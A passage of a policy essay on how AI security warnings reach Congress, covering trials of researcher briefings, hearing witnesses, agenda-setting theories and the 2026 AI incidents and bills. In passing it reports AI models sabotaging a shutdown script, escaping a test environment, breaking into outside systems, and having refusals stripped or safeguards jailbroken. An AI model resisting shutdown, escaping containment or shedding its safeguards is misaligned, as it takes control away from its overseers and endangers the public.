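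An office can click on a link or sign up for a webinar without committing to anything, and a staffer may have done so without telling the legislator. The emails were also about AI in general. A security warning requires more of the office, which has to accept that something is wrong and then act.

A story that wins attention does not necessarily win support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories could undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies. The Schiffs could not have detected this effect because they measured interest, not opinion. A researcher who tells a legislator about a scammer who targeted a grandmother using an unlocked chatbot may get a meeting, but may also leave the legislator thinking that the solution is for older people to be more careful.

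### Whether offices use research once they have it

Crowley and colleagues, whose staff survey appears above, ran what they believe was the first randomised trial of a way to get Congress to use more research. In the service they tested, a trained go-between first asks staff what they are working on and what they don't know, then looks for suitable researchers in a network that has agreed to respond quickly. The researchers meet the staff and may write a fact sheet, suggest a witness or comment on a draft bill, but they don't lobby. Half of the trial was about the researchers. The team also randomly assigned 226 of them to the service or to ordinary training materials.

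The trial took place in the Congress that sat from 2019 to 2021 and covered child and family policy. Offices in the control group received only publicly available research. In the six months after the service began, the 96 offices introduced 2,029 pieces of legislation, of which 405 concerned children and families and 108 of those mentioned research. Compared with the control group, about 23% more of the offices with the service introduced a bill that mentioned research, and about 21% fewer introduced one that didn't. They did not introduce more bills overall. Their staff rated research 7% more highly as a way of understanding an issue, but the trial found no difference in how much they valued it for deciding on a particular policy or defending a position they already held.

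This is the best evidence that contact between researchers and staff changes what offices write, but the effect is modest. The team counted a bill if its text referred to research, so a bill that called for a study could count as much as one that followed the results of twenty. The people who developed the service also evaluated it. A bill that mentions research also may not become law. Crowley and Taylor Scott report in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (2023) that federal bills on behavioural health were over three times more likely to become law if they explicitly cited scientific evidence. The evidence may have persuaded legislators, but it is equally possible that sponsors with experienced staff both cite evidence and know how to pass bills.

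Personal service takes less time than one might expect. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot in which about 30 researchers spent roughly 288 hours on 79 requests from the staff of ten congressional offices. That is under four hours per request and about 29 hours per office. At the same rate, serving all 535 members of Congress would take some 15,400 hours of researchers' time, or about eight people working full time for a year, not counting the go-betweens' time. AI security has few specialists, but it could probably spare that many.

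*SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that sent state legislative offices up to 75 emails about research during 2020 and 2021. Legislators who received the emails referred to research in over 20% more of their social media posts than the control group did. Mentioning research in public is better than ignoring it, but it is far from writing it into law.

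### Who gets to testify

A committee hearing puts a finding on the record, and the committee decides who presents it. May, Koski and Stramp (2016), in *Issue expertise in policymaking*, studied 204 congressional hearings from 1995 to 2009 on protecting critical infrastructure, such as power grids, transport and computer networks. They chose the subject partly because it has almost no organised public. As with most AI security, few voters demand action on it and the benefits of acting are late and uncertain, so experts should have more influence than usual.

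The researchers classified the available testimony by whether each witness mainly discussed a problem, discussed a solution, or reported what their organisation was doing. The table shows the results for hearings on cybersecurity, which made up 56% of the total.

| Witnesses | Share of appearances | Share of their testimony that was mainly about a problem or solution |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | 37% | 17% |
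| Business and industry | 31% | 51% |
| Academics, think tanks and consultants | 21% | 72% |
| Professional associations and advocacy groups | 9% | 67% |
| State and local government | 2% | 33% |

Federal officials, the most frequent witnesses, said the least about security weaknesses. Across all the hearings, the Department of Homeland Security supplied over a quarter of the federal witnesses, but only 13% of their testimony was mainly about a problem or a solution. May and colleagues think both sides treat agency testimony as a report on the agency's work, which Congress oversees, rather than as advice on what to do next. A committee can therefore hold a long hearing on security and learn mostly about agency programmes. The witnesses who discussed problems often came from companies that might profit from the solution.

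Eighty percent of witnesses testified only once, but a few became regulars. Richard Pethia of CERT, the flaw-reporting centre, testified ten times between 1996 and 2003, with much the same message about the urgency of investing in security. Catherine Allen, who ran a technology group for large financial firms, testified eight times. May and colleagues argue that these regulars make policy consistent because they give different committees the same account of the problem. They didn't measure whether testimony led to legislation, but their findings suggest that somebody like Callum McMahon, who discovered the LiteLLM attack, would probably testify once at most, and that a finding lasts longer in Congress if an institution keeps sending someone to repeat it.

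Researchers at leading universities made up a larger share of witnesses at congressional hearings when the subject was newer, according to Dye's draft paper *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty*, which covers about 61,000 hearings from 1969 to 2021. Dye measured novelty by comparing the wording and meaning of the Policy Agendas Project's summary of each hearing with its summaries of earlier hearings in the same policy area. On the House Science Committee, the researchers' share was about six percentage points higher for a fairly novel subject than for a fairly familiar one. Think tanks and federal agencies supplied a smaller share of witnesses when the subject was newer.

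Dye's explanation is that universities reward original work whether or not any politician wants it, so professors have often studied a problem before it becomes political. Think tanks and agencies depend on being useful to policymakers, so they wait until a subject looks likely to last. They then produce briefings that are easier to read, and committees turn to them. The data fit this explanation but can't prove it, because committees might instead call professors on new subjects as a safe choice when nobody knows what to think. Academics testified at only 21% of hearings overall. An AI security researcher who waits for a subject to become respectable in Congress may find that committees are already relying on other witnesses.

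### Demonstrations

Legislative staff can follow a live demonstration without knowing the technical terms. Palisade Research, a California nonprofit, builds demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour for policymakers and the public. In October 2023 its researchers reported that they had spent less than $200 to stop a version of Meta's Llama 2 from refusing harmful requests. In 2025 they showed that some OpenAI models would sabotage a script that was about to shut them down.

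Publication alone did not bring the 2023 result to Representative Bacon's attention. He learned that models without refusals existed at NCITE's exhibition in September 2026, almost three years after Palisade described how to make one. The House Homeland Security Committee had invited NCITE back after its April demonstration, so members evidently thought it worth their time, but nobody seems to have tested demonstrations in a randomised trial.

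Demonstrations also have a weakness that a written report doesn't. Members can't tell how many attempts failed before the one they saw, or whether the answer on the screen was any good. When Representative Garbarino asked about kidnapping a member of Congress, the altered model replied in under three seconds. This proved that the model would answer, but not that the plan would work or that a search engine couldn't have supplied it. A careful presenter would also bring an ordinary model and an expert who could say what the altered one had added.

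### Briefings

Evidence on in-person briefings is better. For *Legislating while Learning* (2018), Zelizer arranged briefings for about 75 members of a Southern state legislature on bills he picked at random, and concluded that the information influenced which bills they supported. The briefings had an advantage over most security warnings because each concerned a particular bill that the legislator could sign. The setting may matter as well as the content. In an experiment published in 2022 by Christian Grose and colleagues, lobbyists changed the position of a legislator's office by taking its staff out to dinner, but not by making the same case at the capitol.

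ControlAI, a British campaign group that wants binding rules on the most powerful AI systems because it fears they could escape human control, has tried briefings on a larger scale. Between late 2024 and May 2025 its staff briefed more than 70 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies, and by December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed its call for regulation. That is an impressive number for a small organisation, but it is weak evidence of what a briefing does, because there was no comparison group and people who accept a meeting about AI are likely to be curious already. Signing a statement is also much easier than defying a party whip. And ControlAI was warning about human extinction, which is not a dull subject. A group explaining 2,337 packages and their version settings might have had fewer replies.

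Some organisers bring legislators to the experts. In 2023 a U.S. Senate working group held a series of forums on AI with more than 150 experts in total. Stanford University runs a three-day course for congressional staff, most recently in August (Stanford HAI, *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Organisers can easily count who came, but attendance doesn't show whether anyone did their job differently afterwards.

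### Technologists on the staff

Fellowships do more than any email or briefing because they put the expert in the office for months. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to work in Congress since 1973, and TechCongress has done the same with engineers and programmers since 2016. A fellow who knows what an API token is can read PyPI's report unaided, explain it to the member the same afternoon and draft the letter. But Crowley and Scott note that these programmes need full-time people and take only a handful of scientists a year, whereas Congress has 535 members and dozens of committees.

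A fellow also joins an office that already has opinions. Faunalytics' *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool* summarises a survey of 68 scientists on two such programmes. The researchers asked which issues the fellows had worked on, whether the office already had a position on each, and whether the fellow used science to defend that position or to work out what it should be. Defending existing positions was a large part of the job. Security findings may suffer less from this than climate or abortion research, because few offices have a settled view on how to store model weights.

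Who pays the fellow also matters. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute was using money from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to pay AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told the newspaper that the funders' worries about long-term catastrophe were drawing attention away from present harms, and that the rules the funders favoured might help the largest AI companies. Horizon said it did not tell its fellows what to think. Offices short of technical staff need outside help, and anyone with enough money to provide it has some kind of interest.

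### Hackers in Congress

Hackers have been coming to Congress since at least 1998, when a group called L0pht testified to the Senate. I Am The Cavalry, a volunteer group that works on the safety of connected devices, now organises visits called Hackers on the Hill, in which security researchers meet staff and explain their work. Legislators have also gone to hackers' events, as Representatives Will Hurd and Jim Langevin did in 2017 when they spoke at DEF CON, a large conference in Las Vegas. Both were already interested in the subject. Hurd had a degree in computer science, and Langevin had co-founded the House's cybersecurity caucus.

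That year's DEF CON did lead to an official decision. The organisers had bought used voting machines and let anyone attack them, and people broke into the first ones within hours. Virginia's election officials had the state's touchscreen machines reviewed. On 8 September, six weeks after the conference and two months before an election for governor, the State Board of Elections withdrew approval from every machine that kept no paper record. About 20 cities and counties had to replace their machines at once.

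Computer scientists had warned about paperless voting machines for more than a decade, mostly in reports as dry as any on AI. A hacker conference then drew a crowd and produced film of the machines failing. But Virginia's officials also had the machines in their own polling stations, had the power to ban them, and could replace them with paper ballots. The state legislature had already ordered the machines removed by 2020, so the hackers brought the change forward by nearly three years.

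## How sudden events win attention that steady warnings do not

One hacking conference got Virginia to act on its voting machines within weeks, after years of warnings had failed to. Political scientists have been explaining cases like this since the 1970s. They use "agenda" to mean the short list of issues that a government is actively dealing with, and they ask how an issue gets onto that list when others that are just as serious and well understood do not. Their main theories come from studies of health, transport, pollution and disasters, but the AI incidents of 2026 are a good test of them.

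### Windows, bursts and boredom

In the late 1970s John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington for his book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He found three largely separate kinds of activity going on at once, which he called streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem because of a statistic, a complaint about an existing programme or a sudden event. In the policy stream, specialists work on solutions, often years before anyone asks for one, and keep the ideas that look workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who would have to agree. The political stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups.

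An issue is most likely to reach the agenda when the streams of problems, solutions and politics meet, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, sometimes because nobody has a solution ready. A persistent advocate, whom he called a policy entrepreneur, usually has to present the problem and the solution together while politicians are receptive. On this account, a researcher who proves that a company's weights are easy to steal has supplied only the problem.

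Which problems governments recognise also depends on what they already worry about. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, applied Kingdon's theory to 63 documents on AI strategy that the US government published or collected between 2016 and 2020. The documents often mentioned ethics in general terms, but the events and statistics they cited as reasons to act were overwhelmingly about economic growth and foreign competition, and rarely about harm AI might do to people.

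In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied the sudden events in Kingdon's problem stream, covering earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or a sign of worse harm to come. The harm is also concentrated in one place or community, and officials and the public learn of the event at about the same time. The last condition matters because officials who hear first can prepare an explanation or keep the matter quiet. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of March 1989 met every condition. Congress had argued about oil spill liability for more than a decade, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the spill.

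The theft of model weights would meet few of these conditions. It could take months, leave no visible damage and remain known only to the company. The encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* cautions that not every event works as a focusing event, and that the effects of events vary by time and field.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied whole policy areas over several decades. They found long periods in which a few specialists in an agency, a committee and an industry quietly ran things, separated by short bursts of rapid change. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium. During a burst, attention attracts more attention, because politicians who had ignored a subject see their rivals taking it up. Baumgartner and Jones point out in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* that Congress did not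 create Medicare in 1965 through a series of small adjustments.

Anthony Downs had described how such bursts end two decades earlier. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he argued that public attention to a domestic problem usually passes through five stages. At first, only experts and a few interest groups worry. Next, the public becomes alarmed, often after dramatic events, and is confident that somebody can fix the problem soon. The public then gradually learns how much a solution would cost and who would have to make sacrifices. Interest declines as people become discouraged, feel threatened or get bored, and a newer problem draws their attention. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional attention, though usually more than it had at the start.

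Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if it did not harm most people, arose from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and was not exciting or no longer exciting. Jailbreak tools for open models fit this description well. Few people know that these tools have harmed them, millions benefit from free models, and the tools stop being exciting once a reporter has tried one. Downs also believed that conditions are usually much worse in the first stage than by the time the public notices, so a lack of public attention is not evidence that a problem is small.

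### The friction model

Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, put the pattern of long calm and sudden change into equations. They start with an imaginary institution that can act without any cost or delay. Its response is

R = βS

where S is the strength of a signal, meaning information that something needs attention, and β is the amount of response that each unit of signal produces. Real institutions do have costs. Somebody has to notice the signal and find out more about it, and then everyone with the power to block a decision has to agree. If these costs are fixed at C, the response is

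R = βS − C

as long as βS is larger than C. Below that point there is no response at all.

Suppose, for example, that β is 1 and C is 10. Researchers send a legislature a warning of strength 3 every month for a year. Each warning falls below C, so the total response is zero. A single event of strength 20 then produces a response of 20 − 10 = 10, even though the twelve warnings add up to 36. If the researchers had presented all twelve warnings together, as one signal of 36, the response would have been 26.

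Whether steady warnings or a sudden event gets the larger response depends on how much effort an institution needs to act. In a simple model, the response to each signal is its strength minus that effort. If the effort is 1, 12 warnings of strength 3 each get a response of 2, for a total of 24, while one event of strength 20 gets 19. The event gets the larger response once the effort is above about 1.5. This helps explain why the same finding can get no reaction from a legislature but a quick one from an agency like CISA, which needed no votes to issue its alert about PHP.

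Jones and Baumgartner regard the fixed cost as unrealistic. Opponents rarely bother to block a tiny change, and when a signal is very strong, some of them join the majority and demand even more than the facts justify. Costs therefore tend to fall as the signal grows. They admit that nobody knows the exact formula, but in their simulations they cube the signal, R = βS³, so weak signals produce almost no response and strong ones produce a disproportionate one. The last row of the table uses this formula, with β set at 1/400 so that the event still gets a response of 20.

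| Version of the model | Response to twelve warnings of strength 3 | Response to one event of strength 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No cost | 36 | 20 |
| Fixed cost of 1 | 24 | 19 |
| Fixed cost of 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Cubed signal | 0.8 | 20 |

In all these versions the legislature forgets each warning before the next one arrives. Jones and Baumgartner also simulate an institution in which the unanswered part of a signal carries over to the next period. With a threshold of 10, the fourth monthly warning would bring the total to 12 and trigger a response, as would the eighth and the twelfth. The pressure can also fade, because good news in one month cancels some of the bad news from earlier months. So whether steady warnings work depends on whether anyone keeps track of them. An institution that sends the same witness year after year, as CERT did with Richard Pethia, helps a committee somewhat with this.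 When staff leave after two years, the committee loses their memory of earlier warnings.

The evidence for the model comes from federal budgets. Jones and Baumgartner collected the yearly percentage changes in dozens of US spending categories from 1947 to 2003. If officials had responded in proportion to many separate pieces of information, the changes should have formed a bell curve, because sums of many independent quantities usually do. Instead, there were far more tiny changes and far more very large ones than a bell curve would have. To check that lopsided attention could produce this shape, they combined five random indicators. The result was close to a bell curve when all five had equal weight, but it had a tall peak and long tails when one had a weight of 80% and the others 5% each.

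This is good evidence that budgets change in bursts, but weaker evidence about why. The bell curve depends on the pieces of information being fairly independent, and a war or financial crisis can change many of them at once. Even a sensible government might then make some very large changes. The budget figures also can't show whether the warnings officials ignored deserved attention.

### Before and after July 2026

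On 17 December 2025 two subcommittees of the House Homeland Security Committee held a hearing on AI, cybersecurity and other new technology. A month earlier Anthropic had reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its Claude Code tool to automate most of the work in several successful intrusions. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2025), members of both parties accepted that the danger was real but did not know how to respond. Josh Brecheen, who chairs the oversight subcommittee, called the hearing "such an exploratory exercise for so many of us". The witnesses from Anthropic and Google mainly asked for better channels to share information with the government. Andy Ogles, the cybersecurity chairman, told them, "You've got our attention," and said a working group with industry was possible.

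In Kingdon's terms, the members had a problem and no agreed solution. The friction model does not describe this failure, because the warning had already reached them. They needed a proposal specific enough to vote on, not a thirteenth warning or a more exciting one.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in the week before OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July 2026. Two days later, on 23 July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported fines of up to $2 million a day for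 having no kill switch and up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the rules covered.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed the FRONTIER Act on the same day, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among its five original cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, with stricter duties for larger developers. The sponsors of both bills announced them less than two weeks after the first news of the break-in. They had probably drafted most of the text before then, and the event gave them a reason to publish.

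On 3 August the leaders of Ogles's subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general separately wrote to tell the company to preserve its data on the incident. House Democrats sent their long lists of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic a week later. In September, current and former employees of both companies caused fresh alarm by warning publicly that advanced AI could threaten human survival.

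Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that these warnings had revived older proposals. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on their 2025 bill to create a federal programme for evaluating AI systems. They wrote that the July incidents had "removed lingering doubts" that AI agents could do serious damage to computer networks. On 16 September the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and a coalition of other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders, citing the summer's incidents as grounds for mandatory standards, independent audits and the protection of stronger state laws (ARI, 2026). Kingdon would have recognised this as advocates attaching their existing solutions to a new problem. A legislature that began drafting only after an accident would take much longer to respond and would probably write a worse law, so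 the practice is useful even though it can look opportunistic.

Members of Congress wrote letters about the incidents more readily than they voted on bills. U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) describes a letter of 16 September in which ten House members, three of them Republicans, called the incidents "warning shots". They said dozens of bipartisan bills had cleared committees and could go to the floor at once. The next day Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The Speaker, Mike Johnson, had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess ending after the November elections. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill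 switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three AI bills in the Senate and no timetable for a vote on any of them.

The friction model fits this sequence quite well if some official acts are harder to bring about than others. A letter needs one signature, a bill needs a sponsor and some drafting, and a floor vote needs the Speaker's agreement. The July event was strong enough to produce a letter and a bill but too weak to produce a floor vote. But the timing could explain as much as the model does, since any issue that arises in late July of an election year is soon followed by the August recess and then a campaign.

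On 19 November, House members also launched a more durable body, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which will bring in outside experts to brief members and will promote bipartisan bills. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, noted that 7 of its 26 founding members were Republicans, which was striking given the White House's opposition to regulation. The press release cited the July break-in and Anthropic's later disclosures as reasons for forming the caucus.

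A caucus can't pass or block anything, but it may keep some members interested after the newspapers have lost interest. Downs expected bursts of attention to have lasting benefits like this, because organisations founded at the peak usually survive it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) later tested part of his theory on the American government and found that agencies reorganised most during the peak of public concern or immediately afterwards. Anyone who wants a permanent office to handle dull findings therefore has a fairly short time to ask for it.

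### The bills in December

The proposals had become stronger by December, when Downs's theory would predict declining interest. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a newsletter of 4 December, compares three main proposals for regulating the most advanced models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

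| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backers | Representatives Beyer and Jacobs, Democrats, and Maloy, a Republican | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representative Trahan, a Democrat |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet government safety standards | A developer needs approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |
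| Other notable features | Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | A full licensing system | The least prescriptive of the three |

None of these proposals is law. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with a Republican backer, is still a discussion draft. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking. The July version was meant to spare companies a patchwork of state rules, but none of the December proposals would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues see this delay as the bill's biggest problem.

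These proposals will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, so the political stream will also change. Five months is too short to refute Downs, who gave no fixed length for his stages. New incidents at other companies and the employees' warnings kept adding to the alarm, and each may have restarted the cycle. Meanwhile the White House, which doesn't need a floor vote, has given the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

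Public alarm can move legislators even without a vote. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about 4.9 million public messages about AI on Twitter with 1,477 from members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. When the public discussed AI more, members later did too, and this link was stronger than any other among the public, the press and Congress. It held only for AI in general and its economic side. More public discussion of AI's ethical and social risks was not followed by more from members. The study can show which group spoke first but not that one influenced the other, and the public mood about AI has changed a great deal since 2019.

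### Events that focused nobody

Focusing events are easy to identify in hindsight. Many incidents before July 2026 looked as if they should have drawn the same attention. In August the newsletter Digital Spirits listed several, and its *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) argues that officials had ample reason to expect what happened at Hugging Face.

| Incident | What happened | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
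| Chinese state hackers, reported November 2025 | Claude Code did 80–90% of the work in several intrusions | Front-page news, then the December hearing |
| Mexican government, December 2025 to February 2026 | An attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records | Little coverage |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The model got out of a closed test environment and posted on public web pages | Little notice; the account was in a 244-page document |
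| JadePuffer, July 2026 | A security company reported the first ransomware attack that AI had run from start to finish | A few specialist outlets |

The Mexican case did far more direct harm than the July incident. The stolen records included those of taxpayers and victims of domestic violence. If officials' attention depended on harm alone, the Mexican case would have been the turning point. Digital Spirits suggests that presentation made the difference. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic themselves said publicly that the incidents mattered, whereas little-known security firms reported the Mexican attacks.

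That explanation has some support but does not cover every case. Anthropic published a report devoted to the Chinese campaign in November 2025, and the story made front pages, but interest had largely faded by the new year. Other differences may also matter. The models in July acted without any criminal directing them. The company at fault was American, so Congress had somebody to question. The victim was a well-known company in the same industry, and the news came out within days. The Mexican attacks went on for two months in another country, so to an American legislator they were neither sudden nor local. With four or five incidents and at least as many possible explanations, nobody can say which was decisive.

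Birkland's definition is somewhat more useful than hindsight because anyone could have applied it before seeing the reaction. By that definition, the July incident was more likely to become a focusing event than the Mexican attacks, and the April escape was among the least likely. But the definition would also have led people to expect a bigger reaction to the Chinese campaign than it got.

The earlier incidents may also have contributed to the response. In one version of the friction model, unanswered signals accumulate, so each ignored warning brings the threshold a little closer, although the response is credited to the last one. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote of "recent incidents" in the plural, and the coalition's letter referred to the summer's "wave". *Modeling reactive attention among congressional witnesses during the COVID-19 pandemic* found a similar pattern in another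 field. The number of witnesses at congressional hearings peaked as their attention shifted from the pandemic's possible effects to its current ones, and this shift coincided with a rapid rise in unemployment. A slow-moving statistic eventually had much the same effect as a sudden event. The events of 2026 can't show whether the earlier AI incidents built up pressure in this way, since a sudden strong signal alone would have produced the same letters and bills.

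In June 2026 the Commerce Department acted without a public event to prompt it, putting export controls on two leading AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality and briefly suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. Jailbreaks are among the least newsworthy kinds of finding, but the department could respond easily to this one because it already had the power to act alone.

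### What an event leaves out

Jones and Baumgartner use the term "indicator lock" for officials' habit of judging a complicated situation by one vivid sign. Their example is the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. American policymakers already had plenty of information suggesting problems there, but they treated it as irrelevant until newspapers published photographs of prisoners being abused. They then had to change their view all at once.

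Lieu's kill-switch bill is a response to a vivid fear, that a model will run out of control while people watch helplessly. There may well be incidents like that. But Anthropic learned of its own models' break-ins only by searching old test records, months afterwards in at least one case. A kill switch would not have helped, because nobody knew there was anything to stop. The models had got into outside systems through weak passwords and services that required no login, after a misunderstanding left an internet connection on. Fixing those faults takes better passwords, checks on test networks and somebody to read the records promptly.

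The December proposals have a similar slant. Hashim and colleagues single out features that concern the testing, approval and pace of new models. These features would do little to protect the packages that accepted the poisoned LiteLLM release, or to address open models that people have already downloaded and altered. The July event therefore drew attention to AI security as a whole but steered most of the proposed remedies toward models that act on their own.

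Dull provisions can gain support by being in the same bill as exciting ones. The kill switch bill's duties to report incidents and keep forensic records are roughly what an investigator of any AI break-in would want. The original FRONTIER Act also included incident reporting. Either duty would probably have attracted fewer cosponsors and less press in a separate bill. The people with the best chance of using an event to get a neglected problem addressed are those who can show, within a few days, which paragraph of someone else's bill should cover that problem.

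### Neglect and sound filtering

Legislators have to ignore most warnings. Thousands of people tell them every year that something terrible is about to happen, and many of those people are wrong, exaggerating, or selling something. A committee that investigated every claim would have no time for the serious ones. Jones and Baumgartner describe how a sensible institution would sort them: it would average many indicators, counting the most relevant and historically reliable sources more heavily, and respond to the result. Such a legislature might do nothing about securing model weights for years and be right, as long as it had considered the evidence, but its inaction could also mean that nobody had looked.

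A single case rarely shows whether a committee was wrong to ignore a warning. If a theft follows, the decision may still have been reasonable given what the committee knew at the time. Reporters also write about the ignored warnings that came true and forget the rest. Comparing groups of warnings is fairer. Suppose a committee receives 200 security warnings and follows up 20. Five years later, independent specialists judge that 8 of those 20 were serious (40%), compared with 9 of the 180 it ignored (5%). The committee sorted the warnings well, even though it ignored nine serious ones and followed up only eight. If the specialists instead judged 72 of the 180 to be serious, also 40%, the committee did no better than if it had chosen at random.

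The specialists would have to judge each weakness itself rather than count the disasters that followed. Otherwise a warning that led to a repair would look like a false alarm, because nothing bad happened afterwards.

Comparing similar warnings would also help. If two findings are about equally dangerous and officials respond only to the one with a famous victim, they are filtering by salience. Researchers could test this as the Schiffs did with their emails, by randomly varying the story while keeping the facts and severity the same. The timing of a response is also evidence, because officials who filter properly change their minds when they learn something new, not when they see a photograph of what they had already read about.

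By these standards, the reaction in July 2026 was partly justified. Digital Spirits notes that OpenAI's model had developed its own zero-day, which the models in Anthropic's incidents had not, and that it had done so without being told to attack anyone outside. That was new information about what models could do, and a sensible committee would have raised its estimate of the danger. The earlier silence about the Mexican attacks is harder to defend, because they had already shown that AI could help one attacker do enormous damage to a government.

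The members at the December 2025 hearing, by contrast, had taken the warning seriously but lacked a remedy. The same seems true of models that no longer refuse harmful requests, which the House Homeland Security Committee thought important enough to see demonstrated twice. Calling either case neglect would suggest that louder warnings would solve the problem.

It is usually impossible to tell why committee staff ignored a dull finding, because there is no public record of which AI security warnings they received, which they read and why they set the others aside. A simple log of each warning's date, sender and claim, with a one-line reason for the decision, would be enough. It would also help staff with the counting that the friction model requires, because a new staff member who received a twelfth warning could see the eleven similar ones before it. Few committee chairs are likely to want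 such a log, since reporters would ask to see it after the next theft.

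## How committees and bills handled the theft of model weights

Committees can act only within their jurisdiction, so the way people describe the theft of model weights affects which committees can respond. If it is trade secret theft, the response is lawsuits and prosecutions, which the Judiciary Committees oversee. Prosecutors took this approach in 2024, when they charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing confidential files about the company's AI computing systems. If it is espionage, it is a matter for the intelligence agencies, which can warn companies and look for spies. People can also describe it as a defect in something the armed forces buy, which the Defense Department can deal with in its contracts. If they describe it as bad security at a private company, no federal agency has the job of setting security standards for AI developers, and Congress would have to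 pass a new law before any agency could set them.

One theft may fit all of these descriptions, but the remedies work at different times. Prosecutors can punish someone who has copied the weights but can't get the copies back, and contracts and standards help only if they are in place before the theft.

### Six committees with a claim

Lewallen (2021), in *Emerging technologies and problem definition uncertainty*, examined the same difficulty in American cybersecurity policy. New technologies kept giving hackers more to attack, and each addition gave more committees and agencies grounds to claim authority. Uncertain about the nature of the problem, Congress relied heavily on testimony from agency officials and focused on how existing regulations might apply. Lewallen argues that divided authority can lead to piecemeal measures and a reliance on existing rules that benefits the regulated industries.

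May, Koski and Stramp also found that officials were the most frequent witnesses, but they attributed this to Congress's oversight of the agencies, which would continue even if everyone agreed on what kind of problem cybersecurity was. The growing number of claims to authority is easier to check, and the theft of AI technology is a good example. At least six House committees took up some version of the issue between May 2025 and November 2026.

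| House committee | When | Kind of problem | What the committee did or considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judiciary | May 2025 | Theft of trade secrets | A subcommittee hearing on possible remedies |
| Intelligence | June 2025 to July 2026 | Foreign espionage | Security guidance from the National Security Agency (NSA); a hearing |
| Armed Services | December 2025 | Security of what the military buys | Rules for defence contractors |
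| Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party | April 2026 | A Chinese campaign to acquire American AI | A hearing; it can't pass bills |
| Science | June 2026 | Too little testing and measurement | A centre at NIST, the standards institute |
| Homeland Security | April to November 2026 | Chinese models in American products | A joint investigation and report with the Select Committee |

How a committee first describes a subject affects what its witnesses talk about. The House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Our Edge* records its subcommittee's hearing on trade secrets and AI. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's CSET and a former member of OpenAI's board, accordingly concentrated on trade secrets and competition in CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*. Another witness, the former Trump administration cybersecurity official Nicholas Andersen,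 said it might be time to treat AI infrastructure as critical infrastructure, The Washington Times (2025) reported. That label covers power grids and water systems, among other things, and CISA coordinates their protection. Andersen's suggestion would therefore move much of the subject to another committee, Homeland Security.

### RAND's five levels

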